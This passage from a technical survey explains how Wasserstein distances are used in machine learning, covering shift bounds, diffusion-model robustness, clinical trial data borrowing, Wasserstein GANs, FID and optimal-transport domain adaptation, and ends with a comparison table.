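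### Separating covariate shift from concept shift

A covariate shift changes the inputs, and a concept shift changes how labels depend on them. Unlabelled data can reveal only covariate shift. The usual way to measure concept shift is to compare the source and target labels at the same input, which is impossible if the two sets of inputs don't overlap.

Chen and Xia solve this by comparing labels at matched inputs. They find the coupling that minimises W1 between the inputs plus a small KL penalty, as in Sinkhorn's algorithm. The minimum is the covariate shift, S_cov. The concept shift, S_con, is the average W1 between the label distributions at the matched inputs. If the model has Lipschitz constant L, and the loss has constants A in the prediction and B in the label, then

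target error ≤ source error + L·A·S_cov + B·S_con

The proof first couples the inputs, then couples the labels for each matched pair. The choice of order 1 is theoretically motivated, since the average loss of a Lipschitz model depends on the average distance moved.

Despite their names, both parts can be positive even when the labelling rule stays the same. Suppose the label equals the input in both domains, and every input rises by t from the first to the second. Labels at matched inputs then differ by t, so S_cov and S_con are both t (ignoring the penalty). A model that returns its input makes no errors in either domain, but the bound allows an average absolute error of 2t.

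The estimate of S_con uses single labels instead of label distributions, so label noise also inflates it. If 10% of binary labels are flipped at random in both domains, matched labels disagree 18% of the time even without any shift. Chen and Xia bound this bias in terms of the noise.

Chen and Xia tested the bound on data from a competition to predict the temperature at which enzymes lose their structure. They trained on 60 enzyme families and treated each of 120 others as a target. The bound was usually slightly above the actual error and followed it closely. They conclude that concept shift between families makes the task so hard. That may be right, but some of the measured concept shift could come from a shift in the inputs, as in the example above. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the bound was much looser but still followed the trend in the error.

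### Diffusion models under W2 shifts

A diffusion model generates images or other data by reversing a process that gradually adds noise. To do this, it learns the score, the gradient of the noisy data's log density. Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, study how far a trained model can be from a target distribution that lies within W2 distance r of the training distribution.

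The Gaussian noise is what makes W2 the natural choice. In the process they study, a data point x becomes, after time t, a Gaussian centred at e^(−t/2)·x with variance 1 − e^(−t) in every direction. The KL divergence between the Gaussians that start from x and x′ is

|x − x′|² / (2(e^t − 1))

The noisy source and target are mixtures of such Gaussians. The KL divergence between two mixtures is at most the average KL divergence between paired components, for any pairing, so a W2-optimal coupling gives a bound of W2²/(2(e^t − 1)).

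Luo and colleagues extend this to a model trained on n examples from a bounded region in k dimensions. If the reverse process stops at a small time t, the best possible worst-case KL divergence is of order

1/(n·t^(k/2)) + r²/t

for r up to about √t. More training data shrinks the first term but not the second. If the source lies in a subspace with fewer dimensions, its dimension replaces k in the first term, and again the second doesn't change. Stopping at a larger t reduces both terms but leaves more noise in the generated data.

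The bound depends on r², so outliers affect it strongly. In the earlier example of 1,000 points at 0, the bound is 1,000 times as large when one point moves 100 as when every point moves 0.1. The KL divergence itself is also sensitive to the outlier in this example, because the noisy source has almost no density near it. The results cover one noise process and assume that a computer can run the reverse process exactly, so they don't directly describe the large image generators in use.

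### Borrowing patients from an earlier trial

A clinical trial needs fewer new patients if it reuses the control group of an earlier trial. But the earlier patients may differ from the current ones, which can make a useless drug look effective. In *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Kimura and Tamano (2026) assume that the earlier control group lies within a W1 ball of radius r around the current one. The ground distance between two patients is the distance between their characteristics plus the difference between their outcomes.

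Under this distance, the outcome has Lipschitz constant 1, so the mean outcome can differ by at most r. If earlier patients have weight w in the estimated control mean, the bias is at most w·r. The method subtracts this bound from the estimated treatment effect before testing it, and chooses the w that maximizes the worst-case chance of detecting a real effect.

For continuous outcomes, any order p would give the same correction, because raising every outcome by r moves the distribution a distance of r for all p. The order matters for yes-or-no outcomes, because changing a share s of them moves the distribution a distance of at least s^(1/p). A radius of 0.1 therefore allows the response rate to change by up to 10 percentage points under W1 but only 1 under W2. W1 is easier for doctors and regulators to interpret, since its radius is the largest allowed change in the response rate.

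Kimura and Tamano set the radius to 1.5 times the estimated W1 in simulations with continuous outcomes, 200 current patients and 500 earlier ones. When the two trials matched, borrowing the earlier data raised the chance of detecting a real effect from 40% to 77%. When the trials differed in both patients and treatment effects, pooling the data could produce false positives every time. The new method kept the false-positive rate at 2.7% or below, close to the intended 2.5%, by borrowing almost nothing when the differences were large.

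The example with real data is much less convincing. It uses a trial of the drug panitumumab for colorectal cancer, in which 12.8% of control patients responded to treatment, and an earlier trial in which 36.7% did. With r = 0, the method borrows the equivalent of 294 patients, and the estimated benefit of the drug falls from 15.6 to 6.5 percentage points. Setting r = 0 assumes that the control groups have the same distribution, but the observed response rates alone imply a W1 of at least 0.239. Kimura and Tamano nevertheless call the result an optimal balance between efficiency and validity. When r is 0.10 or more, the method borrows nothing and the estimate stays at 15.6 points.

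### Wasserstein GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a second network that compares its images with real ones. In the 2017 Wasserstein GAN, this second network, called the critic, estimates W1 through its dual form. The method uses order 1 for computational reasons, because the duals of higher orders need a pair of functions instead of one.

The original method limited the critic's slope by keeping every weight within a small range. This makes the critic's Lipschitz constant at most some K that depends on the size of the network. The critic's value is then at most K times W1, which is good enough to train a generator but not to measure a shift. Later methods penalise gradients whose length differs from 1, or rescale each layer to limit how much it can stretch its input.

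Outliers in the training images affect the generator, and the trimmed and capped distances described earlier reduce this effect. Diffusion models have since become central to image generation, as Luo and colleagues note, so Wasserstein GANs are no longer the leading method. The critic that Wasserstein GANs use to estimate W1 is still useful for other tasks, such as training a network to produce features with similar distributions in the source and target.

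### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), also from 2017, became the standard score for image generators, and researchers still report it widely. It passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records 2,048 features for each image. It then fits a Gaussian to each set of features and computes the squared W2 between the two Gaussians with the formula given earlier. W2 is convenient here because that formula requires only means and covariances, which avoids solving a matching problem.

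FID has several known weaknesses:

- It ignores everything except means and covariances. A feature that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal feature. The FID between them is zero, although their true W2 is 0.64.
- It is biased upwards in finite samples. If the features were independent standard normal variables, two sets of 50,000 images from the same source would have an FID of about 42 instead of 0. Real features are correlated and vary less, so the bias is smaller, but scores from different numbers of images still aren't comparable.
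- It has no protection against outliers. If one image in 1,000 lies 100 standard deviations away in a single feature, it alone adds about 5.4.
- Its ground distance comes from a classifier of everyday photographs, which may overlook differences that matter in medical scans, for example.

### Moving labelled data to the target

Some domain adaptation methods use the optimal coupling itself. They move each source point to the average of its destinations in the target, keep its label, and train a classifier on the moved points. These methods usually minimise squared distance, as in W2, because the average is the point with the smallest mean squared distance to the destinations.

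Outliers in the target can distort the moved points, and a change in class shares leads to wrong labels. In the earlier photo collection, for example, at least a tenth of the mass would move from dogs in the source to cats in the target. Unbalanced transport reduces both problems by leaving some mass unmatched.

Naumann and colleagues use a distance to choose which features to discard, rather than to move points. They removed the image features that contributed most to the distance between two domains, then gave each target image the label of its nearest source image. Removing those features raised accuracy across twelve pairs of domains, for features from all six networks they tried.

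The table lists these uses, along with adversarial training, gradual domain adaptation and conformal prediction, which earlier sections describe.

| Use | Order | Ground distance | Treatment of outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring features | W1 | Difference in value, often in standard deviations | None |
| Monitoring predictions | W1 | Difference in prediction | None |
| Explaining a shift | Any finite p | Straight-line or similar distance | A higher p gives them a larger share |
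| Covariate and concept shift | W1 with a KL penalty | Distance between inputs or embeddings, and between labels | None |
| Bounds for diffusion models | W2 | Straight-line distance | None |
| Borrowing trial data | W1 | Patient characteristics plus outcome | None |
| Wasserstein GANs | W1 | Usually pixel distance | None in the original; later versions trim or cap |
| Fréchet Inception Distance | W2 between fitted Gaussians | Straight-line distance between Inception features | None |
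| Moving labelled data | Usually W2 | Straight-line distance between features | None, unless the transport is unbalanced |
| Adversarial training | Usually W∞ | Largest pixel change or straight-line distance | The limit on each image excludes them |
| Gradual domain adaptation | W∞ in 2020, any p since 2022 | Distance between inputs, later with labels | A low p reduces their effect |
| Conformal prediction | W1 or Lévy–Prokhorov | Difference in score | Lévy–Prokhorov lets a share ε move any distance |
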